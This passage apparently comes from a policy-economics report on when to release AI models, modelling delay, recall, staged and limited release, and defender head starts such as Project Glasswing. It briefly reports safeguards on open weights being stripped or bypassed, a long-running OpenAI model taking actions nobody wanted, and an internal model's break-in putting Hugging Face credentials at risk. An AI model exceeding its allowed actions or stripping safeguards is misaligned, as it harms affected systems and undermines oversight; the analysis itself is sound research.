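A developer could accept being unable to recall open weights if the safeguards trained into them stayed in place, but the available evidence suggests it shouldn't count on that. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported that, in tests of DeepSeek's R1, ways of getting around safeguards improved as fast as the safeguards. They also cited a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training when adapting it to their own purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

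That evidence is more than a year old, so it doesn't cover the newest models. It is much more about whether people can remove safeguards, or damage them by accident, than about how many would-be criminals try to remove them. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop someone with little skill or patience.

In Commey's model of release policies, sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from open weights, but the safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' useful work by 13 percent. With these illustrative figures, publishing weights with safeguards is much better than publishing them without. Publishing without safeguards can be better if there is little opportunistic misuse to deter, because the safeguards then hinder defenders for almost no gain.

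A developer should judge the danger of open weights by what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. OpenAI did something like this before it published gpt-oss in 2025, when it tested versions it had trained further for harmful purposes. Safeguards may reduce the number of people who misuse the model, but they don't let the developer take back the weights.

### Adding recall to the running example

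Suppose the developer in the running example releases its model now and watches what happens. If the model is dangerous, there is a chance K that the first year of public use will reveal it. The developer can then withdraw the model with chance R, which prevents the second year's loss of 30. Releasing now is worth 4 + 0.2 × R × K × 30, or 4 + 6RK. Waiting is still worth 2 + 6L, where L is the chance that a year of testing without release would reveal the danger. Waiting is therefore better only if

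L − R × K > 1/3.

| L | K | R | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5 | Release now |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | Release now |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 7 | 8 | Wait |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Wait |

Open weights have an R of 0, which gives the earlier rule that L must exceed one third for waiting to win. With full recall and equal learning (R is 1 and K equals L), releasing now is always ahead by 2, the first year's expected benefit. Even with full recall, waiting can win if public use is much worse than testing at revealing danger, as in the last row. "What waiting teaches and what only release teaches" examines which of the two is likely to reveal more.

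The result for full recall also depends on the first year having a positive expected value. If the chance of danger is 0.3 instead of 0.2, that value is 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, and a developer that could learn just as much by waiting should wait. With full recall and equal learning, the now-or-never rule is right again, but the developer should apply it to the first year alone.

For a hosted model, R is below 1 even if the developer can always shut off access, because some harm continues afterward. Suppose that after the developer withdraws a dangerous model, stolen copies, distilled models and saved answers still do a quarter of the harm. Lawful users lose their benefit of 10 and the remaining harm is 10, so the second year is worth −10 instead of −30. That is two thirds of the improvement a complete recall would bring, so R is in effect two thirds. If learning is perfect either way, releasing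 and waiting are then tied at 8. If three quarters of the harm would continue, withdrawing the model gains nothing.

A developer or government may also withdraw a safe model by mistake, as Anthropic thinks happened in June. If a safe model's benefit is 10 a year, withdrawing it for the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July would lose about 0.5, not counting any loss of trust. Leaving a dangerous model in use for a second year would mean a loss of 30. It can therefore make sense to withdraw a model briefly while people check the evidence, even if the alarm is probably false. Developers can't take this precaution once they have published the weights.

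### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

R measures whether a developer can undo the release, not whether anyone can undo the harm. Nobody can reverse a death or make an intruder forget a secret. Such harm can happen without a release. IM1, for example, put some of Hugging Face's credentials at risk while still an internal model. A permanent release can also cause repairable harm. If a model with open weights turns out to be good at writing spam, its copies will circulate indefinitely, but people can filter the spam.

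If a dangerous model in the running example did all its harm soon after release, as a single loss of 80 instead of 40 in each of two years, releasing now would still be worth 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 4, and waiting with perfect learning would still be worth 8. But the power to recall the model would add nothing, because the harm would already have happened by the time the developer learned of the danger. Hosted access would therefore give no more protection than open weights, no matter how reliable the off switch was.

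Suppose instead that the developer can never recall the model, but that by the second year software companies will have repaired every flaw it could exploit, whether or not the developer releases it. Releasing now is worth 2 in the first year and 10 in the second, for a total of 12. Waiting is worth 10, all of it in the second year. Releasing now is still better, even though it is permanent, because nothing the developer could learn by waiting would change what it does in the second year.

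The value of being able to shut off hosted access depends on how much of the possible harm would happen before the developer could notice and react. Fraudulent emails do their harm gradually, which leaves time to intervene. A single successful use of a biological weapon may not leave that time, so the ability to switch off the model is a much weaker reason to release it early.

The permanence of a harm is not a separate reason to delay, because the now-or-never rule already counts the full harm of a death, and adding a penalty for permanence would count it twice. Commey's model avoids similar double counting by separating ordinary misuse, which accrues each year, from a one-time loss that covers only what the yearly figures leave out. Open weights carry this one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies. Commey sets it at zero for controlled access in the main case, but notes that a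 break-in at the provider could cause one there too.

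## What waiting teaches and what only release teaches

So far, the running example has taken as given L, the chance that a year of testing without release would reveal a danger, and K, the chance that a year of public use would reveal one. Both depend on whether people can find out that a technology is dangerous before anyone uses it.

### Independent and dependent learning

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about an uncleared forest would arrive with time, whatever the government did. In 1984 Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, considered a decision maker who can learn about a development only by doing some of it. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) by separating the two cases. In *independent learning*, the information comes from something other than the development, such as a research programme. In *dependent learning*,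 it comes from the development itself.

Independent learning never weakens the case for delay, and it strengthens that case whenever the information could change the decision. Dependent learning can weaken it. Fisher and Hanemann thought it was clear without algebra that people have more reason to undertake some of a project if they can learn about it only by undertaking it. In the running example, a developer that will learn nothing until it publishes its model's weights gets 4 by publishing now and 2 by waiting a year.

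How much this matters depends on whether development is the only source of the information, and on how much development it takes. In Fisher and Hanemann's example of oil off the California coast, a company can't be sure that a site holds enough oil to be worth extracting until it drills exploratory wells. But the main uncertainty about wild land is usually what people would lose by developing it, and biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann therefore thought that learning without development was often the more relevant case.

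Testers can learn some things about an AI model before its release, but not others. They can find out whether it writes working attack code without giving it to anyone else, much as the biologists study the plants. But how many people would use it to attack hospitals, and how often they would succeed, depend on the behaviour of people who don't yet have it.

Independent learning also takes work. Fisher and Hanemann point out that information usually costs money and has to be sought out. Research is worth paying for only if it costs less than the gain from deciding with the information instead of without it, and in the running example that gain is only 4 even if the information is perfect. A company that locks a model away for a year and studies nothing has an L close to zero. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, argues similarly that the case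 for pausing AI depends on learning during the pause.

### When time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model AI adoption when all learning is independent of adoption. An economy has many sectors, and each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and in that case, which they call a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They work out when each sector should switch if the decision maker counts everyone's gains and losses and cares only about the average result.

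The decision maker starts with a belief μ, the probability that there will ever be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, so the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear (λ = 0.05), μ falls to about 13 percent after 10 years without a disaster, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

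A sector should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)].

O is what the sector produces each year with the old technology. N is the quality of the new technology and α is how well it suits the sector, so the sector would produce αN with it. After a disaster, the new technology also does damage of δN a year in that sector. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, the discount rate is ρ, and the old and new technologies improve at rates gₒ and gₙ.

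The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that a disaster arrives, and the bracket is the present value of a trapped sector's losses, which are the old output it would have gone back to and any damage beyond its new output. A sector that can switch back does so at once and loses nothing. This is close to Bernanke's rule, which also compares the gain from acting today with the chance and size of a mistake.

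Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4 percent and an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year. Damage after a disaster ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They set the chance of disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the paper also covers lesser harms. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

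Those decades depend heavily on two inputs. The first is that a disaster would take 20 years on average to become apparent. If it took one year on average, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give full adoption after about seven years in the slower-growth case. The second is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so a sector gains nothing by switching on the first day. If the new technology were twice as productive from the start, about a quarter of sectors should switch at once and the rest within about 23 years. The model supports gradual adoption more firmly than any particular length of delay. An AI company deciding whether to hold back an AI model for three months would learn much faster, and it already has a useful product.

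### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the two cases above, the first sectors adopt sooner with faster growth, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last ones should switch later.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth lowers the best level of adoption for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's quality, so a better system for writing disinformation does more harm when someone misuses it. Second, when most of the value lies far in the future, losing a little of it at the start matters less. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

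The running example shows the same thing. Suppose the model doubles in power in its second year, so that its benefit rises to 20 and its harm, if it is dangerous, to 80. Waiting with perfect learning still gives up the first year's expected benefit of 2, but it now avoids a 0.2 chance of a net loss of 60, up from 30. The advantage of waiting therefore rises from 4 to 10.

If only the benefit doubles and the harm stays at 40, the loss avoided shrinks to 20 and the advantage of waiting falls to 2. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same reversal in their *Online Appendix* (2024). When damage is fixed instead of growing with the technology, faster growth speeds up adoption, and full adoption comes much sooner. It also does so in sectors where the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces. The surprising result therefore applies to capabilities whose harm grows as they improve and would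 outweigh their benefits. Skill at cyberattacks may well be one of them, since the same improvement helps both attackers and defenders find flaws.

In the model, the disaster can happen, and people can learn from it, even if no sector has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

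### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can undo it. The derivation below follows Gans (2024), a January 2024 draft of the paper.

The draft has two periods, as in the running example. In the first year the developer chooses a scale of release x, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone who would use the model). Benefits and harms are proportional to x. If the model is dangerous, the first year reveals this with probability x. Releasing a dangerous model to half of its possible users therefore has a 50% chance of revealing the danger that year, and holding the model back reveals nothing.

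Start with a release that the developer can undo completely. In the running example the first year is worth 2x. The second year is worth 2 if the developer learns nothing. With probability 0.2x, it discovers a danger and avoids a loss of 30, which adds 6x. The total is

2 + 8x,

which is highest at x = 1, where it equals 10. A larger release brings more benefit and more information, so a partial release makes no sense.

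Learning by use can even justify releasing a model that looks like a bad bet. If the chance of danger is 0.3, the developer loses 2 on average in the first year, and the now-or-never rule is never to release. But full release reveals the truth, and in the second year the developer has a 0.7 chance of a safe model worth 10. The total is −2 + 7 = 5, compared with nothing from holding back. This works up to a chance of 0.4. (The draft prints a cutoff that would be two thirds here, but its own payoffs give 0.4.)

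Now suppose the developer can't take back whatever it has released. Discovering a danger then helps only with the people who don't have the model yet. The developer discovers the danger with probability 0.2x, and by not releasing to the remaining 1 − x it avoids a loss of 30(1 − x). The total value is

2x + 2 + 0.2x × 30(1 − x) = 2 + 8x − 6x².

This is highest where 8 − 12x = 0, so the best first-year scale is two thirds. That scale is worth about 4.67, compared with 4 for full release and 2 for holding back. Waiting alone teaches nothing, but the developer still leaves out a third of users because a discovery is useful only if there are still people to protect.

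For other numbers, with benefit b, harm d and no discounting, the best scale is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2μ(d − b)),

as long as the result is between 0 and 1 and the plan is worth more than never releasing. The draft prints a different formula, which gives five sixths in the running example. That is a mistake in the algebra: by the draft's own objective, a scale of five sixths is worth 4.5, less than the 4.67 from two thirds. The draft also implies that some release is worthwhile until the chance of danger reaches one in three, but its objective gives a limit of about 0.29. At one in seven or below, the developer should release to everyone at once, which is the same threshold as with perfect learning from tests.

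Neither slip changes the direction of the results, which Gans collects in a table. Each entry compares a developer that can learn with one that can't. "Optimistic" means that expected benefits exceed expected harms. In the running example, this is true when the chance of danger is below one in four.

| | Developer can undo the release | Developer can't undo the release |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Release more | Release less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
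| Learning in the lab | No change | Release less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The lower right entry is the usual case for delay, under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. The entry above it is less familiar. At a chance of 0.2, learning by use cuts the best scale of an irreversible release from all users to two thirds of them. At 0.27, a developer that expected to learn nothing would never release, but one that learns by use should release to about 45 percent of users. "Release more" refers to the gain from each extra user, so an optimistic developer that would release to everyone anyway has a stronger reason to do so.

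### Which harms only use reveals

Gans' conclusion depends on whether people can discover the harms that matter without release. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans (2024) explains that laboratory tests can measure a system's direct effect but not what happens after people adapt to it. For example, an AI tutor might make students lazier at first and then lead schools to teach differently. Laboratory results carry over well when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs or building materials.

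These harms are gradual, and people can usually respond to them, but biological weapons are different. Testers can find out without a large release whether a model gives accurate instructions for growing a pathogen, and the clearest evidence that public use could provide is an attack. K might be high for such a danger and still be of little use, because the evidence arrives after the harm. Gans' model partly allows for this, since users suffer harm in the first year, but only one year's worth.

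The strongest version of the case for learning by release comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), Altman said he expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology, but that the only way to deal with AI's risks "is to ship product and learn". If that were true, L would be zero and a delay could teach nothing. The evidence from AI companies' own tests, discussed below, doesn't support so strong a claim.

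Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, proposes more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause or a quick release of everything, to find harms while they can still be limited. The size of the experiments is therefore important.

### How much use is enough

Fisher and Hanemann criticised Freeman for assuming that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Gans assumes instead that learning is proportional to scale. Most testing falls between the two, because the first thousand users find more new problems than the next thousand.

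Guerreiro and colleagues build this into a model of *beta testing*, the release of a product to a limited group to find its faults. The chance that the test is informative is

(number of users / κ)^α,

up to a maximum of 1. Here κ is the number of users that guarantees a result. The exponent α is below 1, so each extra user adds less than the one before. As α approaches zero, even a tiny test is enough.

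The next table applies different learning curves to the irreversible release in the running example. In the third row, α is one half, so the chance of discovering a danger is the square root of the share of users.

| How the first year reveals an existing danger | Best first-year scale | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Everyone | 4 |
| The chance equals the share of users | Two thirds | 4.67 |
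| The chance is the square root of the share | About half | 5.12 |
| A tenth of users reveal it for certain | One tenth | 7.6 |
| Tests without release reveal it for certain | Nobody | 8 |

When a trial with a tenth of users is enough to learn from, the best plan is nearly as good as learning perfectly without release. Whether learning depends on release then matters much less, because a small trial gives most of the benefit of both kinds of learning.

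The table assumes that a release to a tenth of users stays with that tenth, but anyone who has a copy of open weights can pass it on. A developer can limit the scale of an irreversible release only by limiting what it releases, for example by publishing a weaker version first, as OpenAI tried in 2019.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI therefore published them one at a time, from smallest to largest, in February, May, August and November 2019. Each publication was permanent, but OpenAI could still decide what to do with the next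 size up. In August, it said it might change its plan to publish the largest version if misuse of the third version or a partner's research gave it reason to stop.

Some of what OpenAI learned came from research that didn't depend on public release. OpenAI gave four universities and research institutes access to GPT-2 under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. According to OpenAI, the largest scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the second largest and 6.07 for the third. The small gap between the top two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute further trained GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies and showed that extremists could use it to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own software identified text from the largest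 model about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

OpenAI gathered evidence about actual misuse by watching what people did with the versions of GPT-2 it had already published. It monitored online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing the model, mostly among people with little technical skill, and this talk had declined by mid-May. They found only a few explicit plans for misuse and no actual misuse in public forums. They warned that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe, and said that several governments had experimented with the model.

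Such silence is more reassuring when the watchers are more likely to notice misuse. Suppose a developer starts with a 20 percent probability that its model is dangerous, then sees nothing wrong for several months. If it had a 50 percent chance of noticing a real danger, the probability of danger falls to about 11 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the probability stays above 18 percent. Forum monitoring was a reasonable way to catch amateurs, but not intelligence agencies.

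The evidence also came from smaller versions than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to publish, and criminals may ignore a model because it is weak. Solaiman and colleagues thought a simple public tool for producing text in bulk could lead to serious misuse, though they couldn't predict when.

Meanwhile the choice was starting to matter less. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich built one but decided not to publish it. By November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, as an example for other developers.

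People who worked on GPT-2 still disagree about how to interpret its cautious release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the caution to a belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company says it now expects gradual progress, in which it can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later left OpenAI, had argued that GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it had learned at each one.

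What happened in 2019 supports Brundage on this. OpenAI held back the larger versions while it learned from the smaller ones, and it had said in advance what might change its mind, so the staged release combined delay with learning by use. The release is weaker evidence on whether the delay was justified, because the feared misuse didn't appear while OpenAI was watching.

OpenAI moved to hosted access for its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. Two years later, it concluded that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. Misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI had feared most, and the company had found weaknesses in its existing tests. This is a reason to expect K to exceed L for everyday misuse, at least with the tests of the time, though OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing models.

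### What tests, limited access and real use have revealed since

The recent evidence is mostly about models that act on their own for long periods and models that answer questions. Developers' tests still help show what such models can do. After only a few weeks of further testing in August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks. That short delay changed what the company believed, so L was well above zero in that case.

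Tests are worse at showing that a model is safe. The biology tests of 2025 could not rule out that models would give a novice real help, and by August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. A test that every new model passes cannot measure how much more capable the models have become. Developers can make harder tests, but L falls with each new model unless they do so as fast as their models improve.

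Even a good test can miss a danger that appears only in long, realistic work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited number of its own people. New kinds of failure appeared that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. The persistence that makes long-running models good at open-ended problems also gives them more chances to take actions that nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access, changed the model's training and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

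OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It says a test is most useful when it resembles real use, including in how long the model works. It found that when a model did better on the tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. Gans similarly argued that laboratory results carry over when conditions in the lab match those outside. If OpenAI is right, use can improve testing, and a company that learns from one model's failures starts with a higher L for the next.

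OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment. It does show that real use can expose dangers that tests miss. But the users were a limited group inside the company, so it isn't evidence that the public needed access to the model to reveal those dangers. In terms of the table above, a small fraction of the eventual users was enough to reveal the problem.

Internal use can cause harm too, though, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The risk depends on how well the developer confines the model while its staff use it. A developer that gives an untested model access to the open internet is testing it at other people's risk.

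Giving outsiders limited access adds more varied work and more independent judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as a restricted release meant to produce information about risks before a wider release. Anthropic's stated purpose was to give defenders a head start, so the information may have been more of a by-product than Guerreiro and colleagues suggest.

Testing with vetted partners also reveals only part of the danger. A security team at a large company will find out whether the model damages systems by accident and how good it is at finding flaws. It won't find out how criminals would use the model, because vetting is meant to keep them out. So even with thousands of users, limited access can be a poor test for misuse while working well for accidents.

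Public access brings in people who try to get round the safeguards. Within three days of Fable 5's general release in June 2026, the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass. But these were skilled researchers reporting a problem, and a developer could invite people like them to attack a model on its own servers before release. Public use has a clearer advantage in showing which techniques ordinary criminals adopt and how often they try.

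Patel's proposed 90 days of public use relies on that advantage. The proposal is most convincing for harms that build up through many small incidents, such as fraud, where the first hundred cases can help prevent the next hundred thousand. It is much weaker for harms that might happen all at once.

### Combining tests with limited access

A developer can test a model while giving some users access to it. Suppose that in the running example a year of tests would catch half of all dangers, and that giving a tenth of users access on the developer's own servers during that year would catch half of those the tests miss. Together they would catch three quarters. The first year is worth a tenth of the usual 2, or 0.2. The second year, when the developer releases the model unless it has found a danger, is worth 2 + 6 × 3/4 = 6.5. The total is 6.7, compared with 5 for a year of tests alone and 4 for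 publishing the weights now.

Hosted release to everyone comes closer to matching the trial. If it also revealed three quarters of dangers, and the developer had an even chance of successfully withdrawing a dangerous model, releasing now would be worth 4 + 6 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 6.25, slightly less than the trial. If the chance of successful withdrawal were above about 60 percent, immediate hosted release would be better, because it would provide the same information and a full first year of benefits.

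The trial is worth less for malicious misuse than this calculation implies. If vetted users reveal nothing about how criminals would behave, then during the year the developer finds only the half of the dangers that the tests catch, and the trial is worth 5.2. The developer can raise that value by paying outside experts to act like criminals during the trial, which does less harm than waiting for real criminals to reveal the dangers.

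## Using the delay to build defences and policy

A security researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells its maker in private and publishes the details 90 days later. If the maker releases a patch sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find. Researchers wait so that fewer computers will still have the flaw when attackers hear about it, not to find out whether the flaw is dangerous.

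A developer can hold back an AI model to give others time to prepare. During the delay, software companies can patch flaws, firms that make DNA to order can start checking orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can pass laws and set up agencies to enforce them. The delay then reduces the harm, even if the developer learns nothing new about the model.

### Adding preparation to the running example

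Let M be the share of the second year's harm that a year of delay removes. A dangerous model then does harm of 40 × (1 − M) in the second year instead of 40. If the developer waits, learns nothing and releases anyway, it can expect

10 − 0.2 × 40 × (1 − M) = 2 + 8M.

Releasing now is worth 4, so waiting is better if M is greater than one quarter.

If tests during the year would also reveal an existing danger with probability L, waiting is worth

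2 + 6L + 8M(1 − L).

The factor 1 − L appears because the defences matter only for a danger that the tests miss. If the tests find it, the developer keeps the model back. (Once M passes three quarters the formula changes, because the defences are then good enough to make even a model known to be dangerous worth releasing.)

| Share of harm removed (M) | L = 0 | L = 1/4 | L = 1/2 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
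| 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |

Neither an M of 0.1 nor an L of one quarter is enough to justify the delay on its own, but together they gain 2.1, slightly more than the 2 that the developer loses by giving up the first year. Someone who argues against a delay therefore has to show that the combined gain from testing and preparation is too small, not just that each gain is small.

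In Traeger's terms, preparation raises simple option value from 2 to 2 + 8M. It lowers quasi-option value from 6L to L × (6 − 8M), because catching a danger matters less when it would do less damage. A developer can therefore have a good reason to wait even when quasi-option value is zero.

The threshold for M depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If the chance is 0.15 instead of 0.2, M has to exceed two thirds. At 0.1 no amount of preparation is enough, because even a perfect defence would prevent a loss of only 4 in the second year, less than the 6 lost by delaying. At 0.3 a now-or-never choice would favour never releasing the model, but it would be worth releasing after a year of preparation that removed more than a sixth of the harm.

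Preparation can also pay if someone else releases a similar model later. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model at the start of the second year, whatever the developer does. Learning is then worth nothing, because the developer can no longer keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. But if defenders have used the first year to prepare, the second year is worth 2 + 8M instead of 2, and the threshold for M is still one quarter. (Rivals who arrive sooner are a bigger problem, covered in "How rivals and substitutes cut the value of waiting".)

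### Which reductions in harm count

M should include only reductions that would not have happened if the developer had released the model at once. Suppose defenders would remove half of the second year's harm during a delay, but 30 percent after an immediate release. Waiting without learning is then worth 6 and releasing now is worth 6.4. The delay accounts for only 20 percentage points of the reduction, which is less than the 25 needed for waiting to match releasing now.

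One reason to think a delay matters is that problems get harder to fix as they spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who caps how fast a company can scale up a technology. Their main results are about learning, but they also sketch a version in which people can make a harmful technology safe over time, for example through new laws, safety research or vaccines. They assume, but don't test, that the rate at which this happens stays the same or falls as more people use the technology.

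In the running example, suppose a complete remedy has a constant chance per unit of time of arriving while the developer holds the model back, and no chance after release. Waiting without learning is then better if the remedy has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving within the year, which means it would take less than about three and a half years on average.

However, release can also speed up defence. Patel argues that public use alerts governments. A government may also act faster after seeing real attacks than after only reading about possible ones. Release also lets defenders use the model. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a security product that ran on Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. If defenders would do most of their work only once they had the model, delaying their access could even make M negative.

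Defences also differ in which models they work against. OpenAI's work on Astra's safeguards reduces the harm people can do with Astra but not with anyone else's model. A patch protects a computer whichever model an attacker uses, and even if they use none. So the earlier result about a rival's release holds for patches, but not for safeguards on the developer's own servers.

New laws and institutions can protect against many models, but they take longer than patches. Three months may be enough to patch a web browser, but it is rarely enough to pass a law and staff an agency. Developers also can't pass laws themselves, so the delay may be wasted if legislators don't use it. Legislators who act before anyone has used a capability may prepare for the wrong harm, as OpenAI's early experience of misuse suggests. Policy work during a delay therefore depends more on learning about the likely harms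 than patching does.

### The race between defenders and adversaries

A developer can improve on a plain delay by giving defenders the model first. Suppose that in the running example vetted defenders are a tenth of all users. They get a tenth of the first year's benefit, or 1, and do no harm. Waiting is then worth 3 + 8M, so M has to exceed only one eighth. M should also be larger, because the defenders can use the model to look for the flaws an attacker would find with it.

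The head start is useful only if defenders finish their work in time. Commey treats this as a race in which defenders put their protection in place at a rate of μ a year, and adversaries get a substitute for the model at a rate of λ a year. Defenders therefore take 1/μ years on average and adversaries 1/λ. After τ years the period ends and the developer releases the model to everyone. If the rates are constant and the two sides' timing is independent, the chance that defenders finish first is

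μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the period never ended. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the period ends.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need an average of two years (μ = 0.5), adversaries need an average of three months (λ = 4), and the period lasts one year. The chance of success is 0.110. Making the period endless would raise it only to 0.111, because adversaries nearly always finish within the first year.

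| Average time defenders need | Average time adversaries need | Three-month period | One-year period | Endless period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 years | About 1 year | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| About 5 months | 3 months | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| About 5 months | About 1 year | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The bottom row uses the speeds from Commey's main illustrative case. In every row, cutting the defenders' time from two years to five months does more than any extension of the period. Commey concludes that to show it has given defenders a head start, a developer has to compare how quickly they are deploying protection with how quickly adversaries are catching up, because the length of the delay alone isn't enough evidence.

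The formula describes a single typical defender and leaves out failed patches and leaks from the chosen recipients, so it is probably too optimistic for a large group. Its result also differs from M, because winning the race may prevent only part of the harm. If a successful head start removes half of the second year's harm and a late defence removes none, M for a one-year period is 0.35 at Commey's main speeds and about 0.05 in the example with slow defenders and fast adversaries.

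### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a nine-week head start, from 7 April 2026 to the general release on 9 June. The results differed greatly between companies that fixed their own software and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

After a month, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

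Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, less than three weeks before the general release, it had reported 1,596 flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 97, or about 6 percent, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun and that its count probably missed some patches. But it also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

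M is a share of harm, however, not of flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14 percent, against about 2 percent of the rest. They seem to have started with the worst flaws, so harm probably fell by more than the overall count of patches suggests.

By November, the gap between reports and fixes was drawing public criticism. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cited figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which showed that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

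Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its own dashboard, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026) explains the difference in *Glasswing*. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to the report, and only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

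Even the higher figure is only 12 percent. It is twice the share in May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and a patch protects only the computers it is installed on.

Some of the unpatched reports don't describe real dangers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used curl software, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, 19 of the first 34 that Stenberg examined weren't security flaws and six were minor. Maintainers have to spend time on such reports before they can get to the serious ones. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand.

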